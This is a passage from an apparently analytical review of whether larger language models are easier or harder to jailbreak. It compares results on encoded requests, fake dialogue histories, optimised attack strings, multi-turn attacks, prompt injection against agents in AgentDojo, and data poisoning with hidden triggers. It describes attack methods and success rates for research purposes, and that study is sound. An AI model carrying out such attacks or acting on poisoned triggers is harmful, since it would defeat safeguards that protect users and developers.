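Later researchers compared models that are more alike. Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, found that encoded requests worked better on larger Llama 3.1 models. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, found the same in several model families for contrastive questions, which play on opposites. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, gave models a false record of the conversation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran optimised strings and other attacks on models that DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model, R1. The table also includes results from *JailBound* in which attack success peaked at middle-size models. That attack starts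 from prompts in ordinary language and optimises them using the target's weights. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Family | Attack | ASR by size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Encoded requests | 8B, 70B, 405B: rises with size (plotted without figures) | Goldstein and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 | Contrastive questions | Two sizes each: the larger is higher by about 12, 8 and 10 points on three sets of requests (averages that include a GPT pair) | Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025 |
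| Llama 3.1 | Altered dialogue history | 8B: 65.4%; 70B: 73.5% | Meng and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemma 2 | Altered dialogue history | 9B: 28.7%; 27B: 39.4% | Meng and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | Altered dialogue history | mini: 27.9%; full: 52.8% | Meng and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama 3 (no reversal) | Altered dialogue history | 8B: 60.2%; 70B: 22.5% | Meng and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Optimised strings | 1.5B: 33.4%; 7B: 43.1%; 14B: 35.9%; 32B: 55.3% | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
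| Qwen2.5 | Optimised prompts | 0.5B: 38.4%; 1.5B: 19.8%; 3B: 51.2%; 7B: 57.8%; 14B: 71.6%; 32B: 26.4% | *JailBound*, November 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 | Optimised prompts | 0.8B: 28.2%; 4B: 52.4%; 9B: 71.6%; 27B: 45.0%; 35B (3B in use per token): 33.2% | *JailBound*, November 2026 |
| Gemma 3 | Optimised prompts | 1B: 24.4%; 4B: 46.0%; 12B: 65.4%; 27B: 37.4% | *JailBound*, November 2026 |

The table omits two models. One is an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Wu and colleagues tested, left out because DeepSeek built it on Llama and the other four on Qwen2.5. The other is a 9-billion-parameter model that *JailBound* lists as Gemma 3. Google's Gemma 3 launch did not include that size, so it may be a mislabelled Gemma 2.

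### How firm the reversals are

The experiment with encoded requests covers three sizes of one model family, using 50 harmful requests and a single encoding. The experiment with contrastive questions covers two sizes per family, using three sets of 50 requests. With 50 requests, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points. A gap of 8 to 12 points in a single family could therefore easily be due to chance. The average over several families and three sets of requests is more reliable, although the GPT models in it come from different generations.

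Meng and colleagues used more requests, 520 for the table, but tested only two sizes per family. On a second set of 330 requests, the Llama 3.1 reversal grew to 16 points (57.0% to 73.0%), while those for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o shrank to about 1 point each. Results also vary with the attack. The figures above come from one version of the altered history, and another version was slightly less successful on the larger Gemma 2 model (87.7%, compared with 90.6%).

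They also ran four existing attacks on the same models. With the two versions of their own attack, this gives six attacks on four families, or 24 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model. On the set of 520 requests, the stricter of their two automatic judges found that attacks succeeded more often against the larger model in 13 comparisons and less often in 11. Results varied by family. The larger Llama 3.1 model did worse than the smaller one against five of the six attacks, while the larger Llama 3 model did worse against only two, although both pairs have 8 and 70 billion parameters and come from consecutive generations by one developer. One attack worked better on the larger model in all four families, and another worked worse in all four, so a study that used only one of these two attacks would have found a consistent effect of size, with the direction depending on which attack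 it used.

The DeepSeek results have a different problem, which is that plain requests already succeeded 34% to 42% of the time, so attacks had little refusal to overcome. At 14 billion parameters, the optimised strings did worse than plain requests (35.9% against 41.6%), which suggests that the search for strings had failed on that model. At 32 billion, they did better by 15 percentage points. There is a rise from the smallest model to the largest, but most of it depends on the 32-billion-parameter model.

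*JailBound* has the best coverage of model sizes, and its peaks are large. From the peak to the next size up, the ASR falls by 45 points in Qwen2.5, 27 in Qwen3.5 and 28 in Gemma 3. Random variation between training runs could explain a gap of up to about 10 points, so it is unlikely to have caused all three drops. Not every family follows this pattern, however. In Yi, the ASR fell from 65.0% at 6 billion parameters to 47.2% at 34 billion. In Vicuna, it rose from 54.0% at 7 billion to 63.0% at 33 billion, with no peak among the three sizes tested.

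The Qwen2.5 peak needs particular caution because the method may suit Qwen2.5-14B best. A fine-tuned copy of that model wrote the starting prompts, and *JailBound* uses the same model to compare optimisation methods. Before optimisation, the prompts worked on it 16.4% of the time, slightly less often than on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the peak appeared only after optimisation. The peaks in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 are more convincing because they were already present with the starting prompts, at 35.4% and 22.4%.

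### Did the smaller models fail to understand?

The argument from comprehension explains a reversal only if the smaller model had trouble following the attack. Goldstein and colleagues found direct evidence of such trouble with encoded requests. When they encoded a harmless question, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 repeated a meaningless phrase, while the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models answered correctly. They also report that Claude 3.5 Haiku could not handle encoded questions, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. Their 50 harmful requests had 50 harmless counterparts, and they counted unreadable and irrelevant replies separately from refusals. Of these comparisons, theirs comes closest to measuring *u* and *c* separately.

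The results for contrastive questions are harder to explain by greater ability. These questions already worked on the smaller models between 26% and 76% of the time, depending on the family and the set of requests, so those models often understood them. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the larger models' higher attack success rate to better reasoning and instruction-following, but they don't test this explanation. It could be right, since a model may follow a request partly or clumsily, and a modest improvement would be enough for a gain of around 10 points.

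For altered histories, a difference in comprehension doesn't seem to explain why the larger model is easier to jailbreak. One version of the attack worked 57.1% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so a model of that size can follow it. In Llama 3.1, the same version never worked on the 8-billion-parameter model but worked 21.7% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model. The newer small model is unlikely to have lost the ability to understand the attack. More probably, it had learned to refuse, and the larger model had learned this less thoroughly.

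Meng and colleagues give a different explanation, a version of competing objectives. They argue that larger models are more useful, and that this extra usefulness comes at the expense of safety when a developer trains every size for safety in the same way. They assume the safety training is the same because one team releases the whole family at about the same time. In Llama 3, however, the larger model is harder to jailbreak. They suggest that it may have had newer safety data, since the 70-billion-parameter model's training data runs to December 2023 and the 8-billion-parameter model's only to March 2023, but this contradicts their assumption that safety training is the same across a family. If a difference in safety data can hide the effect of size in one family, it can also produce an apparent effect in another.

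The argument doesn't cover optimised strings, because many of them contain nothing for the model to understand. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety training has to grow in proportion to model size, which may be true but is a separate claim. One attack in their set does need deciphering, because it visually disguises sensitive words. Its ASR rose from 32.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 45.0% at 32 billion. The ASR for plain requests also rose, from 34.4% to 40.0%, so deciphering might explain about 7 points of the attack's increase.

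*JailBound* hypothesises that vulnerability peaks at middle sizes because a model's capacity affects both how well it parses a complex attack and how well it infers harmful intent. This is the extended argument, in which models become able to understand an attack before they can recognise its intent, and *JailBound* says it did not test it. The peak moved from 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 to 9 billion in Qwen3.5, which is consistent with the hypothesis, since newer models can usually do more at a given size and the vulnerable range should therefore move towards smaller models over time. But the Qwen2.5 sizes tested did not include 9 billion, and the Qwen3.5 sizes did not include 14 billion, so the true peaks could be closer together.

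The evidence therefore supports the argument well for encoded requests, but much less well for the rest of the table. In most of the other reversals, the smaller model could follow the attack at least some of the time, and its ASR was lower at least partly because it refused.

### Whether safety training closes the range

If a lack of safety training creates the vulnerable range, adding that training should remove it. A direct test would take a family in which encoded requests work better on the larger models, give every size the same extra safety training with encoded examples, and measure ASR again. The larger models' ASR for encoded requests should fall to about the level for plain requests, while an encoding left out of the training should still produce a reversal. The work above doesn't include this experiment, so the evidence comes from changes that developers made for other reasons.

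The oldest example is Claude v1.3, which Wei and colleagues tested alongside the GPT models. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Three of the four public role-play attacks never worked on it, and the fourth worked 9% of the time. Two of the four formats also made it refuse a harmless question. But the training seems to have done little against other kinds of attack. Encoded requests worked 38% of the time, slightly more often than on GPT-4, and one combination of attacks worked 84% of the time.

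OpenAI's o1 is a more relevant case because the skill involved was reading encoded text. Goldstein and colleagues found that o1 tended to block encoded conversations, while the earlier preview version was easier to get past, though they still succeeded against o1 with more effort. A developer can evidently narrow this kind of gap without making the model less able to read the encoding, but one model and a handful of conversations are too little evidence to tell how far.

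The Llama results suggest that a fix may work at one model size and not at another. The version of the altered history that had worked on 57.1% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stopped working on the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, and Meng and colleagues suspect that developers had patched the weakness. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, its ASR rose from 1.0% in Llama 3 to 21.7% in Llama 3.1. The larger model was therefore easier to attack than the smaller one in Llama 3.1, but not in Llama 3.

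## The view that training matters more than size

Meng and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models and two Llama 3.1 models in the same two sizes. The larger model resisted attacks better than the smaller one in Llama 3 but worse in Llama 3.1. Since the sizes did not change, parameter count cannot explain the reversal, which probably comes from a difference in training. The third view generalises from cases like this, holding that data and training methods decide how well a model resists attacks and that size matters little.

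Saying that size "matters little" could mean that it has a smaller effect than training, or that it has no effect. There is good evidence for the first claim. Much of the apparent evidence for the second comes from comparisons that could not have detected an effect of size within a family.

### HarmBench

The view became prominent with *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text-only. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. To study size, they used four of the methods to compare models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families. They found no correlation between size and resistance within a family, but attack success rates differed greatly between families. They concluded that training data and algorithms matter far more than size, contrary to the suggestion in Anthropic's 2022 experiment that larger models are harder to attack.

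They report one exception, the hundred tasks that ask for copyrighted text, on which the largest models had higher ASRs. This is probably because of how the benchmark counts success. For most tasks, an attack succeeds if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even badly, so a program with bugs still counts. For copyright tasks, the reply has to contain the protected text, so a small model that agrees to recite a chapter but cannot reproduce it counts as having resisted. In the formula ASR = *u* × *c*, these tasks add a third factor, the share of accepted requests that the model can carry out. That share grows with size because larger models have memorized more text, so this kind of reversal comes from memorization rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

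The main result is limited too, because it includes no models under 7 billion parameters, where models gain many basic skills. It also conflicts with *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, which found that wrapped requests worked far less often on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than on the 7-billion one. Differences between the attacks may explain some of the disagreement. That study used fixed public templates, while many of the HarmBench methods search for a weakness in each target and may find one at any size.

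Mazeika and colleagues also tested the effect of training more directly. They adversarially trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral on optimised strings, which they kept updating as the model learned to resist them. After sixteen hours of this extra training on eight processors, the model had an ASR of 5.9% against one attack of this type, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 30.2% for the 13-billion one. The trained model's ASR was thus about 25 points lower than that of either Llama 2 model, whereas nearly doubling the size of Llama 2 lowered its ASR by less than 2 points. The training helped less against attacks unlike the ones it used, and the model scored slightly lower on a test of conversation than Mistral's own version (6.0 against 6.5).

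### Fifty-nine small models

Wang and colleagues tested the sizes that HarmBench left out. Their 59 models have 135 million to 5 billion parameters and come from 15 families, broadly defined. They ran 12 attacks, counting plain requests as one, and 61% of the models had an average ASR above 40%.

Wang and colleagues measured the link between size and ASR with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is +1 if a larger model always has a higher ASR, −1 if it always has a lower one, and close to 0 if the orderings are unrelated. The correlation was +0.11 for the average over all attacks, well within the range of chance. But the larger of these small models tended to have a higher ASR under two attacks in meaningful language, one of which also adds an optimised string. The correlations for these attacks were +0.44 and +0.50, and both remained significant after a correction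 for the 65 correlations tested.

The near-zero average therefore combines attacks that work better on larger models with attacks that work better on smaller ones. The pattern is clearer for capability than for parameter count. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of −0.71 with ASR on plain requests, so more capable models refused these more often. The correlation was +0.54 for a multi-turn attack, which leads up to the harmful request over several messages. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following the attacker's reasoning, which is the argument from comprehension again.

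Some direct evidence supports this view. The families that appeared to resist complicated attacks best also gave the replies least relevant to the request. The two MobiLlama models, for example, complied with 53% and 64% of plain requests, but the multi-turn attack worked on them less than 10% of the time. Models that comply with most plain requests have not learned to refuse well, so the attack more likely failed because they lost track of the conversation.

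Training on more data did not reliably protect models either. Models trained on more tokens tended to have lower ASRs on plain requests (a correlation of −0.49), but not on the multi-turn attack (+0.14). If training matters more than size, then the kind of data and the training method must matter as well as the amount of data.

### What a pooled correlation can show

The figure of +0.11 means that someone choosing between small models from different developers could infer almost nothing from parameter counts alone about which is easier to jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence about how size affects jailbreaking within one family.

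Pooling model families can hide the relationship between size and ASR within each family, as two series from the same study show. In SmolLM, the average ASR was 35.0% at 135 million parameters, 51.2% at 360 million and 58.5% at 1.7 billion. In Llama 3.2, it was 29.1% at 1 billion and 39.3% at 3 billion. ASR rose with size in both series, so the rank correlation within each is +1. Pooling the five models lowers it to +0.30, because the Llama 3.2 models are mostly larger than the SmolLM models but mostly have lower ASRs. With enough families that differ in this way, the pooled correlation can be zero, or even have the opposite sign to the correlation within every family.

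The next table compares the smallest and largest models in twelve of the study's series. The study included models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each series is a family in the narrow sense used here.

| Series | Smallest | Average ASR | Largest | Average ASR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135M | 35.0% | 1.7B | 58.5% | +23.5 |
| SmolLM2 | 135M | 33.3% | 1.7B | 52.8% | +19.5 |
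| Gemma 3 | 270M | 20.1% | 1B | 38.8% | +18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 29.1% | 3B | 39.3% | +10.2 |
| MobiLlama | 0.5B | 31.6% | 1B | 38.9% | +7.3 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B | 39.7% | 4B | 44.2% | +4.5 |
| PhoneLM | 0.5B | 41.3% | 1.5B | 44.6% | +3.3 |
| H2O-Danube3 | 0.5B | 51.2% | 4B | 53.9% | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 40.5% | 3B | 43.2% | +2.7 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B | 37.0% | 1.5B | 38.4% | +1.4 |
| MiniCPM | 1B | 43.8% | 2B | 41.7% | −2.1 |
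| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 45.2% | 4B | 40.5% | −4.7 |

The larger model was easier to attack in ten of the twelve comparisons. If size made no difference, ten or more rises would happen only about 2% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that even identically trained models can differ by several points, so most of the individual changes could be chance. But four of the rises exceed 10 points, and both falls are under 5. So reversals are common among very small models, though they don't show up in the pooled correlation.

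The biggest increases in attack success start from tiny models, which fits the argument from comprehension. The two attacks in meaningful language that worked better on larger models never succeeded on the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, but they succeeded 87% and 93% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models. In Qwen3, the 14-billion-parameter model had almost the same average ASR as the 4-billion one. In StableLM-2, the average fell from 68.0% at 1.6 billion parameters to 51.4% at 12 billion, but the direction of the change depended on the attack. The ASR for plain requests fell from 75.7% to 18.6%, while the ASRs for the same two attacks rose from 65.7% to 85.7% and from 80.0% to 94.3%.

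The weaker claim still holds. Llama 3.2 had an average attack success rate of 29.1% at 1 billion parameters, while StableLM-2 had one of 68.0% at 1.6 billion. That 39-point gap is larger than any change in the table, although the two models differ in architecture as well as training. Panfilov and colleagues found outliers that also support this claim, early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their ability predicted.

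Small pooled samples are even weaker evidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success rate across seven models. This would be a strong tendency for larger models to resist attacks better, but with so few models it is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

### Same size, different training

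Comparing models of the same size rules out parameter count as the cause of differences in ASR. In the simplest case, Wang and colleagues tested seven chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters. The versions' average ASRs ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%.

Other comparisons show which parts of training matter. After a model has learned from sample answers, some developers add direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Three pairs of models in the study differ by this step:

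- MiniCPM, with 2 billion parameters, had an average ASR of 41.7% without DPO and 60.5% with it.
- H2O-Danube, with 1.8 billion, went from 53.3% to 62.7%.
- H2O-Danube2, also with 1.8 billion, went from 55.7% to 62.7%.

Models given the extra DPO step often refused at first and then complied. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the preference data weakened refusals because the data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few harmful requests. If so, the problem is the data rather than DPO itself, and preference data that covered harmful requests well might strengthen refusals.

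Distillation gives similar results. On plain requests, the ASR of the DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen2.5 rose from 27.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.4% at 7 billion. Their reasoning usually began with an attempt to work out the answer, without identifying the request as harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distillation data, which seems to have contained little about safety. Two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, had average ASRs of 6.7% and 1.6% across all 12 attacks, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's model of that size.

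This explains why the DeepSeek models were so easy to attack, but not why the larger one was easier to attack than the smaller one, since both learned from the same sort of data. The 7-billion-parameter model may have learned more thoroughly to answer whatever it was asked, or it may have been better at producing an answer that a judge would recognise as harmful.

Adversarial training also made a large difference at a fixed size. Wang and colleagues applied the HarmBench method to three very vulnerable models, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the average ASR fell from 58% to 10%. But the ASR barely changed against the multi-turn attack, which looks nothing like the attack used in training.

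Compressing Qwen2.5 models to fewer bits per weight slightly improved their resistance. Compression is therefore less likely to explain why the small models in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* were so vulnerable, although the compression methods differed. A difference in ability can also produce what looks like an effect of size. A version of Phi-3-mini that accepts much longer inputs was easier to attack than the standard version of the same size. Its average ASR across three attacks that use long inputs was 37%, compared with 23% for the standard version.

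All of these comparisons use models that developers had already released. Wang and colleagues warn that even closely related models may differ in undisclosed ways, which limits what anyone can conclude about causes.

### Changing size with the data held fixed

A better test would train every size on the same data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with Pythia, a family of ten models built for studying scale and trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer so that it would sort texts into two classes instead of writing, which left the models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained every size on the same 20,000 examples for each of six tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email. They did the same for four of the tasks with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to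 14 billion parameters.

Each attack added an optimised string to the end of a text, and succeeded if the model then misclassified a text it had previously classified correctly. Counting only those texts separates a model's resistance to attack from its ability to classify, because errors it already made don't count as successful attacks.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, an attack worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no visible difference. On spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more resistant on film reviews but not on spam.

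The spam result is hard to explain on any of the three views. Larger models did not resist better, an optimised string contains no message for a capable model to understand, and every size had the same training data. The result could still be due to chance, because Howe and colleagues repeated the later training at least three times but Pythia has only one pretraining run at each of these sizes. It does at least show that a reversal can occur in a family whose developer trained every size the same way.

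Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba's Qwen team had trained to refuse harmful requests. This time resistance improved steadily with size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They think this is because of the safety training, since larger models learn more from each example of it. That is plausible, but they did not do the safety training themselves, so they cannot rule out that the larger models received better safety data.

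Howe and colleagues' result also conflicts with *JailBound*, in which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was easier to attack than any of the smaller ones. Differences in training are unlikely to explain the conflict, since both studies tested Qwen2.5. The studies used different attacks, with meaningless strings in one and optimised prompts in ordinary language in the other. They also counted results differently, because Howe and colleagues left out every request that a model had already answered without an attack. Training may explain a good deal about a family, but it cannot explain everything if the same family gives opposite results under two attacks.

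### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers, using Pythia models up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from this pool and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for every model size.

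Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance. They still needed more computing power, because each training step takes more computation on a larger model. A developer with few good examples would therefore prefer the larger model, while one with little computing power would prefer the smaller. The larger models that began with an advantage kept it without increasing it, so training helped all sizes about equally.

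Size did help resistance carry over to some new situations. When the attack string appeared shortly before the end of the text, a position not used in training, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones often lost much of theirs. When it appeared at the beginning, models of all sizes failed to resist reliably. When the training used only random strings, which make a weak attack, small models gained more protection against strong attacks than large ones did. Howe and colleagues suspect that models learn something simple from training on random strings, and that the large models had already learned it.

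### The balance between attack and defence

Attackers can spend more computing power as well. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about this research, describes how predictably that pays off: the log-odds of success rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power spent. With *p* for the ASR, *C* for the attacker's compute, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the model:

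log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × log₁₀(*C*) + *b*

If *a* is 0.5, for example, increasing the attacker's resources 100-fold multiplies the odds of success by 10. The lines for larger models usually start lower and rise less steeply, so an attacker gains less from each increase. Exceptions include one of the attacks on spam.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2% on one text, and how this grows as the defender spends more on adversarial training. Plotted with logarithms on both axes, the answer is roughly a line. If *D* is the defender's compute, *A* the attacker's, *s* the slope and *k* a constant:

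*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

At a slope of 1, doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs. The slopes Howe and colleagues found were all below 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the slope is 0.6 and that after 1,000 units of adversarial training an attacker needs 10 units to reach an ASR of 2%. If the defender doubles to 2,000 units, the attacker needs 10 × 2^0.6, or about 15. An attacker who also doubles, to 20, pushes the ASR above 2%. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, but the attacker needs only 64 times as much. This is what Howe and colleagues mean by saying that offence has the advantage at every size they tested.

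The slope describes how the resources needed for attack and defence grow, not which side needs more. In the example, the defender uses 1,000 units once, while the attacker uses 10 for each text, so attacking 100 texts takes as much as the defence did. An attacker who can reuse one string needs less.

A larger model can also shift the whole line upwards. Suppose a model ten times larger, with the same 1,000 units of adversarial training, takes 300 units to attack instead of 10, and a model ten times larger again takes 9,000. Even if the slope stayed at 0.6, attacking one text would then take more units than the whole defence. Howe and colleagues saw the lines move in this direction as Pythia models grew, and suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. The main evidence comes from sorting spam with models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, so applying it to today's largest chatbots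 is a long extrapolation. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it normally does for a developer.

### Learning from harmful examples

Learning more from each example helps only if the examples are good. In *data poisoning*, an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data. This tests the same ability that makes adversarial training efficient, though it is not a jailbreak, because the attacker changes the model's weights rather than its input.

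*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported an early case of inverse scaling. A poisoned model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as one with 770 million, and larger models learned these errors in fewer training steps.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test on 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and scored from 0 to 1 how much harmful behaviour it had learned. Their analysis avoids the problem with pooled correlations by giving each series its own baseline, so the estimated effect of size comes only from differences within series.

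Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data. For answers to harmful questions, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of parameter count. If that is a natural logarithm, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher. The effect for a political bias was smaller but still statistically significant. The effect for a hidden trigger that makes a model write insecure code was also positive, but could have been due to chance.

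Gemma 2 was the exception, since its larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason, or that the 2-billion-parameter model may be unusually easy to poison. They suggest that the general trend may occur because larger models learn faster from any example, harmful or harmless, or because safety training is easier to remove from them. Comparing how fast each size learns harmless behaviour could help distinguish these two explanations, but they did not do this.

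Later work complicates the idea that larger models need fewer poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data poisoned to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents were a much smaller share of their training tokens (0.00016%, compared with 0.0035%). Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could have missed a moderate difference between sizes, and gibberish is simpler to learn than harmful answers.

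Together, these results suggest how families could show opposite trends even if each developer gives every size the same data. The larger model may learn more fully from that data. Good safety data would then make it harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, while data that rewards helpfulness and leaves gaps in its coverage of harmful requests could make it easier. None of these experiments tested this on jailbreaks, which would require training a whole family separately on each kind of data.

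### When an attack breaks almost everything

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested ten models with 12 billion to about 1 trillion parameters and concluded that size does not predict resistance. The test used 100 harmful requests per model and a multi-turn attack that adapts to the model's replies. The correlation between size and attack success rate (ASR) was −0.12, far from statistically significant.

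The attack succeeded too often for this to be strong evidence about size. Its ASR was between 96% and 100% on six of the ten models. If a larger model halved the odds of a successful attack, an ASR of 50% would fall to 33%, which is easy to see, but an ASR of 99% would fall only to 98%, a difference of one request in a hundred. Real effects of size can therefore be hard to detect when an attack almost always or almost never works.

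The correlation also depends heavily on one model, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, which was among the largest tested and had the lowest attack success rate. The rank correlation, calculated from the published rates, is about −0.08 for all ten models and about +0.22 without that model. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero in a sample this small, and nearly all the models come from different developers.

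The two versions of Kimi K2 are better evidence that training and use matter. Both have 1 trillion parameters, but the attack success rate was 97% for the standard version and 42% for the version that reasons before it answers. Young attributes the gap to the reasoning, but the two versions are separate releases, so further training may account for part of it.

The study includes only one pair of models from the same family that differ in size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The ASR was 78% for the model with 21 billion parameters and 73% for the one with 117 billion, and successful attacks took an average of 9.8 turns on the smaller model and 11.4 on the larger. With 100 requests per model, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points. The models are also closer in size when measured by the parameters they use for each token, 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion.

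## How measurement can create or hide a size effect

Young's multi-turn attack succeeded so often that it could have hidden a real difference between sizes. Measurement can also create a difference, or make attack success appear to rise with model size when it actually falls. This can happen when a small model complies with an attack but cannot produce what the attacker wanted, and the test counts that failure as resistance, as in HarmBench's copyright tasks.

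### Going along with an attack and carrying it out

Let *g* be the chance that a model goes along with an attack, and *d* the chance that it then does the task well enough to count as a success:

ASR = *g* × *d*

The earlier formula, *u* × *c*, covers only *g*. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Goes along (*g*) | Then completes the task (*d*) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% |
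| Medium | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35% |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.95 | 28.5% |

The chance that a model goes along with the request falls with each increase in size, yet the attack success rate (ASR) nearly triples from the small model to the medium one. A tester who saw only the last column might conclude that safety training is weakest in the medium model.

As in the earlier example of encoded requests, the ASR rises as long as ability grows faster than compliance shrinks. Because *d* cannot exceed 1, this kind of reversal should appear only where smaller models struggle with the attacker's task, and it should fade as small models improve.

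The reversal is real for anyone who deploys the medium model, because attackers get what they want from that model most often. But the reversal is not evidence that the medium model refuses less often than the small one.

### AgentDojo's inverse scaling

The best-known case comes from prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models as agents in simulated email, chat, travel and banking accounts. It paired users' tasks with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases. An attack counted as successful only if a program that inspected the accounts afterwards found that the attacker's goal had been met.

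Among ten models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, which the researchers called a form of inverse scaling. They said this was potentially unsurprising, because models that are bad at users' tasks often fail at the attacker's task too, even when the injection has worked. In other words, they suspected that *d* was causing the trend.

Their published figures allow a rough check. The ten models include two pairs that a developer sold as the smaller and larger versions of one generation. The last column below is the ASR divided by the share of users' tasks the model completed when not under attack. If that share approximates *d*, the result estimates *g*.

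| Model | Users' tasks completed | ASR | ASR ÷ tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (smaller) | 36.1% | 12.2% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (larger) | 45.6% | 25.6% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (smaller) | 53.1% | 26.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus (larger) | 66.6% | 11.3% | 17% |

Task ability explains only part of why Gemini Pro had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the smaller Flash. If Flash had been as good at tasks as Pro, its ASR would have risen to about 15.5%, still 10 percentage points below Pro's. In the Claude pair, the larger model had the lower ASR, and adjusting for ability widens the gap. Even in this benchmark, then, larger models were not always easier to jailbreak than smaller ones in the same family.

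Success on users' tasks is a crude stand-in for the ability to complete attackers' tasks, which took anywhere from one step to twenty and may have been harder or easier than the users'. One attacker's task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o, then second only to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at users' tasks, often completed one part but never both. The benchmark scored an attack as failed even when the agent had completed one part.

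Some later agent tests use a looser rule. *SecInfer* (2025), a study of a defence, counts an attack as successful once the model calls the tool that the attacker named. This brings *d* closer to 1, because the model no longer has to complete the attacker's task. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) sorts results into four outcomes: the model refuses, it delivers part of the malicious content, other software blocks its action, or the attack succeeds completely. The share of attacks that the model doesn't refuse is close to *g*, and the share that succeed completely is the usual ASR.

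A low ASR can also come from caution unrelated to the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no injection succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo's tasks under the default instructions. In the records, the model had often put off payments whose details were incomplete. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, which made such delays less common.

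### When two attack success rates are comparable

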